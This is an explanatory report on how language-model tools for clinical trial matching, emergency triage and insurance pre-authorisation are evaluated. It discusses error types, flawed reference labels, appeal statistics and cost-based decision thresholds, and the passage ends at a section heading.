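# AI for clinical trial matching, emergency triage and insurance pre-authorisation: accuracy, safety and validation

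## Three decisions and where a language model enters them

A language model is an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary language. Hospitals, insurers and software companies now use or propose to use these models for three decisions about patients. Trial matching compares a patient's record with the entry requirements of clinical trials to find trials worth considering. Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Prior authorisation (or pre-authorisation) is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay.

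In each case, someone compares a patient's notes with a written standard: a trial protocol, a triage guideline or an insurer's coverage policy. The notes and the standards are mostly prose, which explains much of the interest in language models. The settings otherwise have little in common. A triage nurse has a few minutes and can see the patient, while an insurer's reviewer may have a week and never meets the patient. A search for trials often has no deadline and happens only if someone thinks of it.

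### Rules, scores and language models

Hospitals automated parts of this work long before language models existed. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trial recruitment software, describes the older method, in which staff write database queries for one trial, then search the notes for words that the queries cannot reach. On five trials, one such tool saved between 165 and 1,329 hours of reviewing time. Rule-based software gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect its rules. But somebody has to write new rules for each trial, and a search for "metastasis" also finds "no sign of metastasis".

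A numerical risk score takes a fixed list of values, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure, and returns one number, for example the probability that a patient will need intensive care. Insurance has similar tools. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predictive tools from generative ones, and mentions tools that estimate the chance that an appeal against a denial will succeed. Such a tool learns from the insurer's past decisions, whether or not they were right.

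A language model takes the note itself and returns text, such as an extracted fact, a judgement with a reason, a ranked list or a letter. One model can do all of these without new rules, but its output is less predictable. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same input can produce different outputs. The wording of the instruction can also change the result, and the model can produce a fluent reason that nothing in the record supports. Products often combine the types, for example by putting a database filter in front of a language model or attaching a numerical score to its answer.

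### Matching a patient to a trial

Every trial has eligibility criteria, the conditions a patient must meet (inclusion) or must not meet (exclusion) to enter. An investigator may search a hospital's records for patients who fit one trial, or a doctor may search a list of trials for ones that fit one patient. Ghosh and colleagues counted more than 390,000 trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov in November 2024, though only thousands were active.

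A research nurse or doctor first collects the diagnosis, stage, genetic markers, past treatments and test results from the patient's record, where they may be scattered across years of notes. A language model can extract these facts. The next step is to check the patient against each criterion. In Ghosh and colleagues' formal version of this check, the patient is ineligible if any exclusion criterion applies, the trial is irrelevant if the patient fails any inclusion criterion, and the patient is eligible only if they pass every test.

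That strictness magnifies small errors. Suppose a trial has 20 criteria and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, the model would get all 20 right for only about 36% of patients (0.95 to the power of 20). Real errors cluster, and some do not change the verdict, so the true loss is smaller. Ghosh and colleagues review a study of six stroke trials in which a model scored 0.91 on single criteria and 0.81 on whole trials, where 1 is perfect. A yes-or-no check also cannot record that the notes never mention a criterion.

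*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how TrialGPT 2.0, a current tool from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), handles the remaining steps. Each clinic supplies its own list of trials and a "matching policy", such as preferring trials of treatments over trials of diagnostic tests. If the list exceeds 1,500 trials, a search step first cuts it to a shortlist. The language model then compares the patient with each trial and returns a category (highly recommended, possible match or low fit), a rank, a score, a confidence estimate, and an explanation that lists supporting evidence, conflicting evidence and missing information separately.

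Fang and colleagues distinguish eligibility from recommendation. A patient may qualify for a trial that a good doctor would not suggest, because it offers little over standard care or contradicts the treatment plan. This distinction makes the model's task harder and makes the reference answer (the judgement or outcome used to score a tool's answer) partly a matter of clinical opinion.

Clinicians then confirm or discard the suggestions. At the University of Illinois Cancer Center, a tumour board, where specialists discuss individual cancer cases, reviewed TrialGPT's list alongside one that human reviewers had compiled separately, and chose the final recommendations. Trial staff then screen the patient, often with new tests, and ask for informed consent. The patient can refuse, or leave the trial later. A wrong suggestion therefore has to get past several people before it affects anyone's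 treatment, but nobody rechecks a suitable trial that was ranked near the bottom.

### Rating urgency in an emergency department, and at home

In an emergency department, a nurse decides how urgent each case is, usually soon after the patient arrives. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse assigns a level by working through four questions in order.

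- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or defibrillation? If so, the level is 1.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- **C.** How many kinds of hospital resource will the patient probably need? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, and two or more give level 3. The nurse counts kinds, so three blood tests make one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray make two. Tablets and simple dressings count as none.
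- **D.** Are the vital signs outside the normal limits? For an adult these are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

The scale thus ranks patients by danger at the top and by expected workload at the bottom. It sets no waiting times, unlike scales elsewhere, such as Hong Kong's, whose five categories have targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes. Until a doctor or other provider has evaluated the patient, the nurse can amend the ESI level if the patient's condition changes, and should document why. The Emergency Nurses Association warns against colleagues pressing the nurse to lower a rating because the department is full.

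A language model enters triage after the nurse has written a note. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a typical system, built in Hong Kong. It summarises the note, picks up to two relevant sections of the official guideline, predicts which specialty will take the patient, and finds similar past cases. It then proposes one of the five triage categories with a written reason. This takes about a minute per case. The model received only the complaint, condition on arrival, vital signs and relevant history that the nurse had entered at triage, so it could not use a sign such as grey skin if the nurse saw it but did not write it down. Wong and Wong propose the system as a second opinion that flags doubtful ratings, with the nurse still in charge.

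A chatbot that advises someone at home does a different job from a triage nurse in an emergency department, although people call both triage. Nobody has examined the person, there may be no blood pressure or oxygen reading, and whoever describes the symptoms may not know which ones matter. The chatbot advises the user to call an ambulance, go to hospital, book an appointment or wait, and the user alone decides whether to follow the advice. ESI levels 3 to 5 make little sense here, because predicting whether someone will need one hospital test or two does not determine whether they should leave home. The Emergency Nurses Association intends the scale for nurses with emergency and triage experience. A good score for a model that reads those nurses' notes is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would question and advise someone at home.

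### Asking an insurer to pay

Prior authorisation starts when a doctor orders something, such as a scan, an operation or an expensive drug, that the patient's insurer will cover only with advance permission. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) describe the American process in detail in *χ-Bench* because they built a simulator of it. They developed a handbook of its procedures and policies with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine. In this process, clinic staff check the patient's coverage, gather evidence from the chart, submit the request and answer the insurer's replies.

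At the insurer, staff register the request and look up the plan's policy. A nurse then compares the evidence with clinical criteria for medical necessity, the standard by which an insurer judges whether a treatment is appropriate and covered. In the workflow that Chen and colleagues describe, the nurse can approve the request, hold it for more information, or pass it to a physician, but cannot deny it. The physician may telephone the doctor who ordered the treatment (a "peer-to-peer" call). The insurer then approves the request in full or in part, or denies it, and sends a letter.

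Federal rules set some of these steps for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations*, a physician or another qualified health professional must review any full or partial denial on grounds of medical necessity before the plan issues it, but approvals do not need this review. From January 2026, a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), the agency that runs Medicare, requires plans to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days, and to give a specific reason for each denial. The CMS rule also covers Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes. It excludes drugs, and its deadlines do not apply to plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

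A patient or doctor can contest a denial, but few people have the time or health to go through every stage of appeal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists the stages for Medicare Advantage. The plan first reconsiders its own decision, then the case can go to an independent reviewer, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a court.

Language models are used on both sides of a pre-authorisation request. For clinics, Mello and colleagues describe tools that extract facts from the record, explain why the treatment is necessary, check that the request is complete and draft appeal letters. Insurers have tools that compare requests with the coverage rules, recommend decisions and write the correspondence. Because most requests are approved, Mello and colleagues see clear approvals as the natural place for automation. They worry more about the summaries that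 tools prepare for human reviewers. A physician given preselected evidence and a suggested denial may no longer form an independent view, even though the process formally meets the legal requirement for human review.

### Two ways to be wrong

Each decision can be wrong in two ways, and the two errors usually harm different people. In trial matching, a false suggestion wastes staff time and may raise a patient's hopes for nothing. At worst, everyone overlooks an exclusion criterion and the patient enters a trial that is unsafe for them, though the trial's own screening exists to prevent this. If a suitable trial is missed, the patient loses an option and the trial loses a participant. No event reveals this error, because the patient receives the usual treatment and the record looks normal.

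Only a second search reveals such misses. Fang and colleagues ran TrialGPT alongside the tumour board's usual search for six months, on 27 cases, and trials that the usual search had missed made up 69% of the board's final recommendations. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but it shows that a competent team can overlook most of the usable options without any sign of error. Trials that both the team and the software miss must also go unnoticed.

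*Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2014) defines under-triage as a nurse assigning a less urgent level than the one two experts later agreed on, and over-triage as assigning a more urgent one. The same definitions work for software. Under-triage harms the patient, who waits with a condition that may be getting worse, while over-triage harms whoever is next in the queue. Hospital staff have a fair chance of noticing serious under-triage, because the patient collapses in the waiting room or goes to intensive care a few hours later, and the triage note is in the same record. They rarely trace one patient's long wait to another patient's overly urgent rating.

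Even that feedback is missing when people use a chatbot at home. Someone who follows bad advice to stay in bed may reach a hospital two days later, where nobody asks about the chatbot, so its developer may never hear of the case.

In prior authorisation, a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, and eventually the people who pay premiums. It may also expose a patient to a useless treatment. Insurers hold the payment records and have a strong financial reason to look for such errors. A wrongful denial harms the patient, who waits for treatment, pays for it or goes without, and burdens the clinic, which has to contest the decision. The insurer learns of a wrongful denial mainly when someone appeals.

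Most people do not appeal a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a US health policy organisation, found that plans denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in whole or part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. Roughly 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share of wrong denials may be lower in this group, since people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the plan misjudged the request, because, as KFF notes, the first request may have lacked a document. Appeals are rarer and less successful for insurance bought on the government marketplaces. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that fewer than 1% of denied claims were appealed and that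 insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed, though those figures cover payment claims of every kind. The appeal figures don't show how many unappealed denials were mistakes, and finding out would require reviewing a sample of them.

### The measures

Studies of all three decisions score tools with the same few measures, most of which are calculated from one table of counts. In an invented example, 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department, 50 of them need urgent care according to the reference answer, and a tool flags the cases it rates as urgent.

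| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten of the alarms a nurse sees will therefore be false, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are fairly high. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

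Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89.5% here, but it is a poor guide when cases are rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition present in 5% of notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but finds no cases. On the table above, that model would also have a higher overall accuracy than the tool.

Accuracy is also crude on a five-level scale, since it counts a level 1 patient rated 2 and a level 1 patient rated 5 as equal mistakes. Triage studies therefore often report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted kappa does not distinguish under-triage from over-triage, so readers also need the rate of each.

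Many tools produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But a hospital works at one threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee good results at that threshold.

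Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance of admission, about 80 of them will be admitted. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still state probabilities that are far too high. McKinney and colleagues cite studies in which language models were over-confident in this way. A reviewer who sees "95% confident" beside a recommendation may therefore trust it too much.

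Researchers often judge ranked lists by precision among the top results. If four of the first ten trials on a list suit the patient, precision at ten is 40%. A more lenient measure is the share of cases in which the top ten contains at least one suitable trial, which was about 91% for TrialGPT 2.0 across 288 past cases. Neither measure includes suitable trials further down the list. The NIH's patient recruitment office had 1,373 trials to search, and clinicians labelled at most ten of the top suggestions per case, so sensitivity can't be calculated there. At the National Cancer Institute, clinicians labelled all nine trials on the list.

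## What studies of records and human decisions show about data quality

All of these measures compare a tool's answer with a reference answer. The reference answers contain errors, and so do the written records, which are all the tool has to work from. Researchers have measured some of these errors directly by auditing patient records, trial registries and the decisions of screeners, nurses and insurers.

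### What trial screeners have to work with

Medical records can lack information needed to decide whether a patient is eligible for a trial. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, searched the Mayo Clinic's records of 364 screened patients for information on the eligibility criteria of five dementia trials. They found demographic details for every patient, but no cognitive test scores or genetic test results. They found brain scan markers for only one trial, in 36% of its patients, and information on excluding diagnoses for 67% to 100% of patients, depending on the trial. They used database queries and word matching, so a person reading every note might find more. But trials often run such tests themselves during screening, so some results may not exist when the records are searched.

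Other facts appear twice in a record, with different values. In *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, a study of breast cancer patients, research staff checked the facts that the software had extracted and resolved conflicts between parts of the record. The software's eligibility decisions were 87.6% accurate without this check and 90.6% with it.

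Facts in a record also go out of date. A month-old blood count can't be used if the trial requires one from the past two weeks. Clinicians often copy passages from one note into the next, so "awaiting biopsy" can appear under a new date long after the biopsy. A tool that treats repetition as confirmation would give more weight to the outdated statement each time it was copied.

Public test sets contain few of these problems. The n2c2 set, the most realistic that Ghosh and colleagues survey, has two to five notes, totalling about 2,700 words, for each of 288 patients with diabetes. The TREC sets, from a series of research competitions, use short invented patient descriptions.

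Trial eligibility criteria have their own defects. Xie, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Natural Language Processing Framework for Structuring and Visualizing Clinical Trial Eligibility*, collected 118,159 lines of inclusion criteria from 12,117 industry-sponsored cancer trials, or about ten per trial, not counting exclusion criteria. The layout varied so much that they had to clean the text before they could compare it. Vague wording is harder to fix. Applying a phrase such as "adequate organ function" or "life expectancy of at least three months" requires judgement, and two careful doctors can reach different answers from the same notes.

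A search for trials usually starts from a registry entry, which may not match how the trial is run. *New pharmacotherapies for the erythropoietic protoporphyrias*, a review of trials for a rare disease that makes skin painfully sensitive to light, describes an Australian trial whose registry entry gave a minimum age of 18, although a conference abstract on the results reported participants as young as 12. Software that read the entry correctly would have ruled out a 15-year-old whom the trial might have accepted.

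Between 2019 and 2022, investigators also registered up to 16–18% of NIH-funded trials late, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*. An older study of phase III cancer trials, *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*, found that the registered main outcome matched the protocol exactly in 92.3% of trials. This is at best indirect evidence about the accuracy of eligibility criteria. Neither figure measures how often the registered criteria or recruitment status are wrong, which a matching service would need to know.

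### How well people screen

Human screeners make mistakes even with the full record in front of them. Ghosh and colleagues cite a heart failure trial in which trained but unlicensed staff were right 89.1% of the time overall, and 91.7% of the time on whether the patient had symptomatic heart failure. (A language model scored slightly higher on both.)

Experts also disagree with each other. Li and colleagues report that the two medical experts who labelled n2c2 agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If the experts would have agreed on 70% of the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.54 means they agreed on about 86%. Models have since scored above 0.9 on n2c2. Some of the gap between those scores and a perfect 1 must be model error and some may be label error, but the scores don't show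 how much is due to each.

The TREC sets have a different gap. For the 2022 competition, assessors judged about 700 of the 375,580 trials for each patient, drawn from the competing systems' top results. If every system ranked a suitable trial too low, assessors did not judge it, and no system's score fell for missing it.

### How often nurses assign the wrong ESI level

Patient records may be missing some of the vital signs that triage depends on. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of visits for behavioural health problems, excluded 4.9% of visits because the record lacked a heart rate or breathing rate.

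*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2023) covers triage errors in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses first agreed on a rule for judging from what happened during a visit whether the nurse had assigned the right ESI level.

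The rule depends on how many kinds of resource the patient used and on a list of interventions that mark serious illness. In the table below, an "immediate" intervention is a lifesaving one within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator, a transfusion or admission to intensive care. An "urgent" intervention is either a lifesaving one later in the visit or one of several other treatments, including certain emergency drugs.

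| Level the nurse assigned | Under-triage if the patient | Over-triage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (impossible) | used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no immediate or urgent intervention |
| 2 | had an immediate intervention | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | had an immediate or urgent intervention | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | used two or more kinds of resource, had any listed intervention, or entered hospital | used no resources |
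| 5 | used any resource, had any listed intervention, or entered hospital | (impossible) |

To test the rule, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing its results, and their assessments matched the rule's 96% of the time. Sax and colleagues then applied the rule to every visit. By this measure, nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% of all visits and under-triaging 3.3%.

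The 3.3% figure is low only because most visitors are not critically ill. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of patients who had an immediate or urgent intervention. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving treatment but had been rated level 4.

The over-triage figure is probably too high. Because the records did not capture pain well, the rule counts an error when a nurse correctly rates a patient in severe pain as level 2 and the patient then needs only one blood test. The records also had no consistent entry for simple procedures such as stitches, which ESI counts as a resource, so a patient with a cut who correctly received level 4 and went home with stitches would count as over-triaged. The number of tests also depends partly on the doctor, and Sax and colleagues cite evidence that emergency physicians differ twofold in the resources they use. The nurse's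 rating may also influence what the doctor orders.

Some of the under-triage is also uncertain. Among level 3 patients whom the rule moved up because of an urgent drug, about half had received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that a quick test would have found, while others may have developed it in the waiting room. The study also excluded people who left before anyone saw them, so its count omits anyone who was rated too low and gave up waiting.

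I would therefore treat "a third of visits" as the result of one strict rule applied with hindsight. Earlier estimates, which used other definitions, range from 12% to 45%. The proportion of critically ill patients whom nurses rated level 3 or below is more reliable because it doesn't depend on counting blood tests, but it too applies to version 4 of the scale, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023.

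After adjustment for vital signs, illness and other factors, Black patients also had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, and under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals. People taking insulin or a related diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk, which suggests that a warning from the patient's record could help the nurse. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 stays at one American centre and found that ESI ranked the risk of death or early intensive care less well in patients aged 80 and over (AUROC 0.754) than in those under 65 (0.818). At the same ESI level, the older patients had about twice the risk.

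### What an insurer's denial records

An insurer decides from the file a clinic sends, so a denial may reflect problems with the file more than the patient's condition. KFF's figures on marketplace plans illustrate this, though they cover bills for care already given. Only 5% of the reasons for denial concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative (including duplicate claims and missing information) and 36% were "other". Mello and colleagues add that patient records often lack social facts, such as whether anyone can help at home. Those facts can decide whether a patient needs a nursing facility.

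Coverage rules also change. Since the 2024 plan year, as KFF explains, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage plans from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. A denial from 2022 may have followed the plan's policy correctly but be wrong under today's rules. Mello and colleagues warn that training data may lag behind such changes. If a developer both trains and tests a tool on one insurer's past decisions, repeating that insurer's mistakes raises the tool's score.

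An audit of written policies would not reveal those mistakes. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that the largest Medicare Advantage insurer had reviewed how it develops its medical policies and found minor problems. The review did not evaluate how staff apply the criteria to patients.

### Why successful appeals do not measure wrongful denials

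In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The report covers requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their clinicians appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

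The 95% describes only the denials that someone appealed. Of every 1,000 denials, 180 led to an appeal and 171 to a reversal. If all of the other 820 denials were correct, 17% of the total were wrong. If all 820 were mistaken, 99% were wrong. In general,

share of denials that were wrong = (share appealed × share of those that were wrong) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong),

and the appeal figures contain nothing about the last term. The same sum on KFF's 2024 figures for all Medicare Advantage services gives a range from 9% to 98%. Plaintiffs who quote reversal rates in lawsuits against insurers are quoting a number for a small and unusual group.

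Appealed denials are an unusual sample because people tend to appeal the cases they expect to win. But a frail patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal, so the figures can't show how unappealed denials compare.

Even the limits of 17% and 99% assume that each reversal corrected an error and each upheld denial was right, but some reversals may have happened only because a missing document arrived. HHS OIG concludes from the 95% that some people were initially denied necessary care, which seems fair. It also found that 97% of denials by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of all the requests, were reversed on appeal. A rate that high points to a fault somewhere in the first review, though it does not show how many patients were affected.

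Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare services. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. For inpatient rehabilitation they reversed 43%, with a range of 14% to 86% between insurers. But insurers denied far more of these requests. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the denial rate at 65% for long-term care hospitals. If reversal rates equalled error rates, 1,000 requests for a long-term care hospital would produce 234 wrongful denials, against 114 for a nursing facility, even though the reversal rate for nursing facilities is much higher.

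Data on prior authorization are slowly improving. Medicare Rights Center's *New Public Data on Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* (2026) explains that, since April 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish their rates of denial and of reversal on appeal. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports KFF's analysis of the first release, which put denials at 12% of Medicare Advantage requests in 2025. KFF's figure for 2024 was 7.7%, but it came from a different set of reports, so the denial rate may not have actually risen. Neither set breaks denials down by service, and CMS has acknowledged that it lacks data on denials of specific services.

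### Agreement and accuracy

In all three uses, the easiest reference answer to obtain is the decision someone has already made, since every emergency visit has an ESI level and every pre-authorisation request has an outcome. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage model trained largely on 117,247 cases labelled with the level a nurse had assigned. It also cites Sax and colleagues on how common triage errors are.

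A tool's agreement with such labels can differ widely from its accuracy. If the rule that Sax and colleagues used were exactly right, a perfect tool would agree with the nurses on only 68% of visits, while a tool that copied all the nurses' decisions, including their mistakes, would score 100%. Agreement can also understate accuracy when staff make fewer mistakes. Suppose staff are right on 89.1% of yes-or-no screening decisions and a tool is right on 95%. If their errors are independent, the two agree on about 85% of decisions (0.95 × 0.891 + 0.05 × 0.109), and a study that used the staff's decisions as the reference would report the tool's accuracy as about 85% instead of 95%.

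The usual remedy is a panel of experts, in which several clinicians judge each case separately and then settle their differences. This removes one hurried person's careless mistakes, but not beliefs that all the clinicians share, and it can't supply a test result missing from the notes. For triage, someone must also decide how much of the record the panel sees. Experts who read only the nurse's note can judge whether the rating was reasonable at the time. If they read the record of the whole visit, they are judging whether the rating turned out to be right, and a reasonable rating can turn out to be wrong.

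Researchers can judge triage by patients' later outcomes instead of relying on opinions about the triage. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, name early death and admission to intensive care as the common choices. But good care changes outcomes, so a patient whom the nurse correctly rates as urgent may get treatment quickly, recover, and look over-triaged in the data.

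Death is also an imperfect sign of urgency. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a comparison in which 0.8% of the patients rated least urgent under ESI died in hospital, against 12.4% under a Dutch scale. The original researchers suggested that ESI might carry less risk of under-triage. But some of the patients who died may have been terminally ill and not have needed to be seen quickly.

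Outcomes are less useful for trial matching and pre-authorisation than for triage. Whether a patient joins a trial depends on consent and available places as well as eligibility. A patient who recovers after a denial might have recovered sooner with the treatment.

In independent re-review, people with no stake in the result examine a sample of real decisions without knowing what was decided. *Translating evidence into practice* used a version of this for trial screening. It scored a human screener and an adapted TrialGPT separately against the same expert-settled answers for 55 patients, which measured the person's errors as well as the software's. But TrialGPT had already picked out all 55 as possible matches, so the comparison could not reveal suitable patients it had rejected. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected patients would fill that gap, as reviewing a random sample of unappealed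 denials would for insurers. Re-review takes a lot of clinicians' time, and the reviewers see the same incomplete file. They can judge whether the insurer decided correctly on the records it had, but to find out whether the patient needed the treatment, they may have to ask the clinic for records it didn't send.

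## How error costs and base rates determine whether a tool is safe

A missed emergency and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, and the number of each depends on how common emergencies are among the people who come in. Even with a perfect reference answer for every case, evaluators would need to know these harms and the rate of emergencies to judge whether a tool is safe.

### The threshold for acting

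Consider a yes-or-no choice about one patient, such as whether to send them to an emergency department. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, where cost means harm of any kind. Sending the patient does harm only if they did not need to go, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Keeping them at home does harm only if they did, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Sending them is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

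p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%, and if a miss is ten times as bad, it falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, with B as the cost of a miss and H as the cost of a false alarm.

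The formula can also be used to infer costs from a choice. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. The usual threshold is 10%, and using it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. But discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, so specialists who agree on a woman's risk may still disagree about her operation. A language model's triage advice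 also implies a cost ratio, even if none is stated. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, inferred such ratios from models' answers to written cases.

A threshold is useful only if the probabilities near it are roughly right. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. Errors far from the threshold matter less. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a tool can support the best decision at one threshold even if its probabilities are wrong elsewhere. If the threshold is 9%, an estimated risk of 70% leads to the same action as the true risk of 95%. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities.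 They suggest that a hospital review a sample of its own cases and pick the cut-off with the lowest total cost on that sample. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the relation between its scores and the outcomes stays the same.

A third option is often to get more information before deciding. A nurse can repeat a blood pressure reading, and an insurer can ask the clinic for a missing scan report. Pauker and Kassirer therefore derived two thresholds, and a doctor should get more information when the probability of disease falls between them. The simple formula also assumes that each type of error always does the same harm, but a false alarm does more harm when every bed is full.

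### When emergencies are rare

In a hypothetical emergency department with 10,000 patients, 200 (2%) are critically ill. A tool with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 190 of them and misses 10. It also flags 15% of the other 9,800 patients, producing 1,470 false alarms. Only 190 of its 1,660 flags, about 11%, are correct.

The table adds up the harm at each cost ratio, counting each false alarm as one unit, and compares the tool with a policy of flagging nobody.

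| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Harm with the tool | Harm with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 1,480 | 200 |
| 5:1 | 17% | 1,520 | 1,000 |
| 10:1 | 9% | 1,570 | 2,000 |

With the same error rates, the tool reduces harm if missing a critically ill patient is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, but increases harm if it is only 5 times as harmful. A flagged patient has an 11% chance of being critically ill, and flagging reduces harm only if that chance is above 9% at the 10:1 ratio or 17% at 5:1. The comparison is crude because a department without the tool still has nurses assessing patients, and at 5:1 the hospital could set the tool to flag fewer people.

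The 2% is realistic. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) examined 135,470 adult visits to US emergency departments from 2007 to 2015, of which 2.1% led to direct admission to intensive care or death in hospital. They compared ESI with numerical models that used the information available at triage. In a test set of 40,641 visits, ESI levels 1 and 2 covered 5,814 patients, including 409 of the 823 who were critically ill. A neural network flagged 10,298 patients, including 657 of the critically ill. It found 248 more critical cases than ESI but raised 4,236 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra case found. At that setting, a hospital should prefer the network only if it considers a miss more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. But when Raita and colleagues adjusted the network's threshold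 to suit different weightings of misses against false alarms, it did better than ESI across the whole range they tested.

Base rates also vary between groups of patients in the same department. In Nguyen's data, when ESI level 1 or 2 counted as an alarm, specificity was 69.0% for patients aged 18 to 64 and 47.4% for those aged 90 and over. Yet 20.9% of alarms were correct in the oldest group, against 10.1% in the youngest, because death and early intensive care were more common among the oldest. A test made of written cases can shift the base rate much further. If half the cases were emergencies, about 86% of the invented tool's flags would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

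### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

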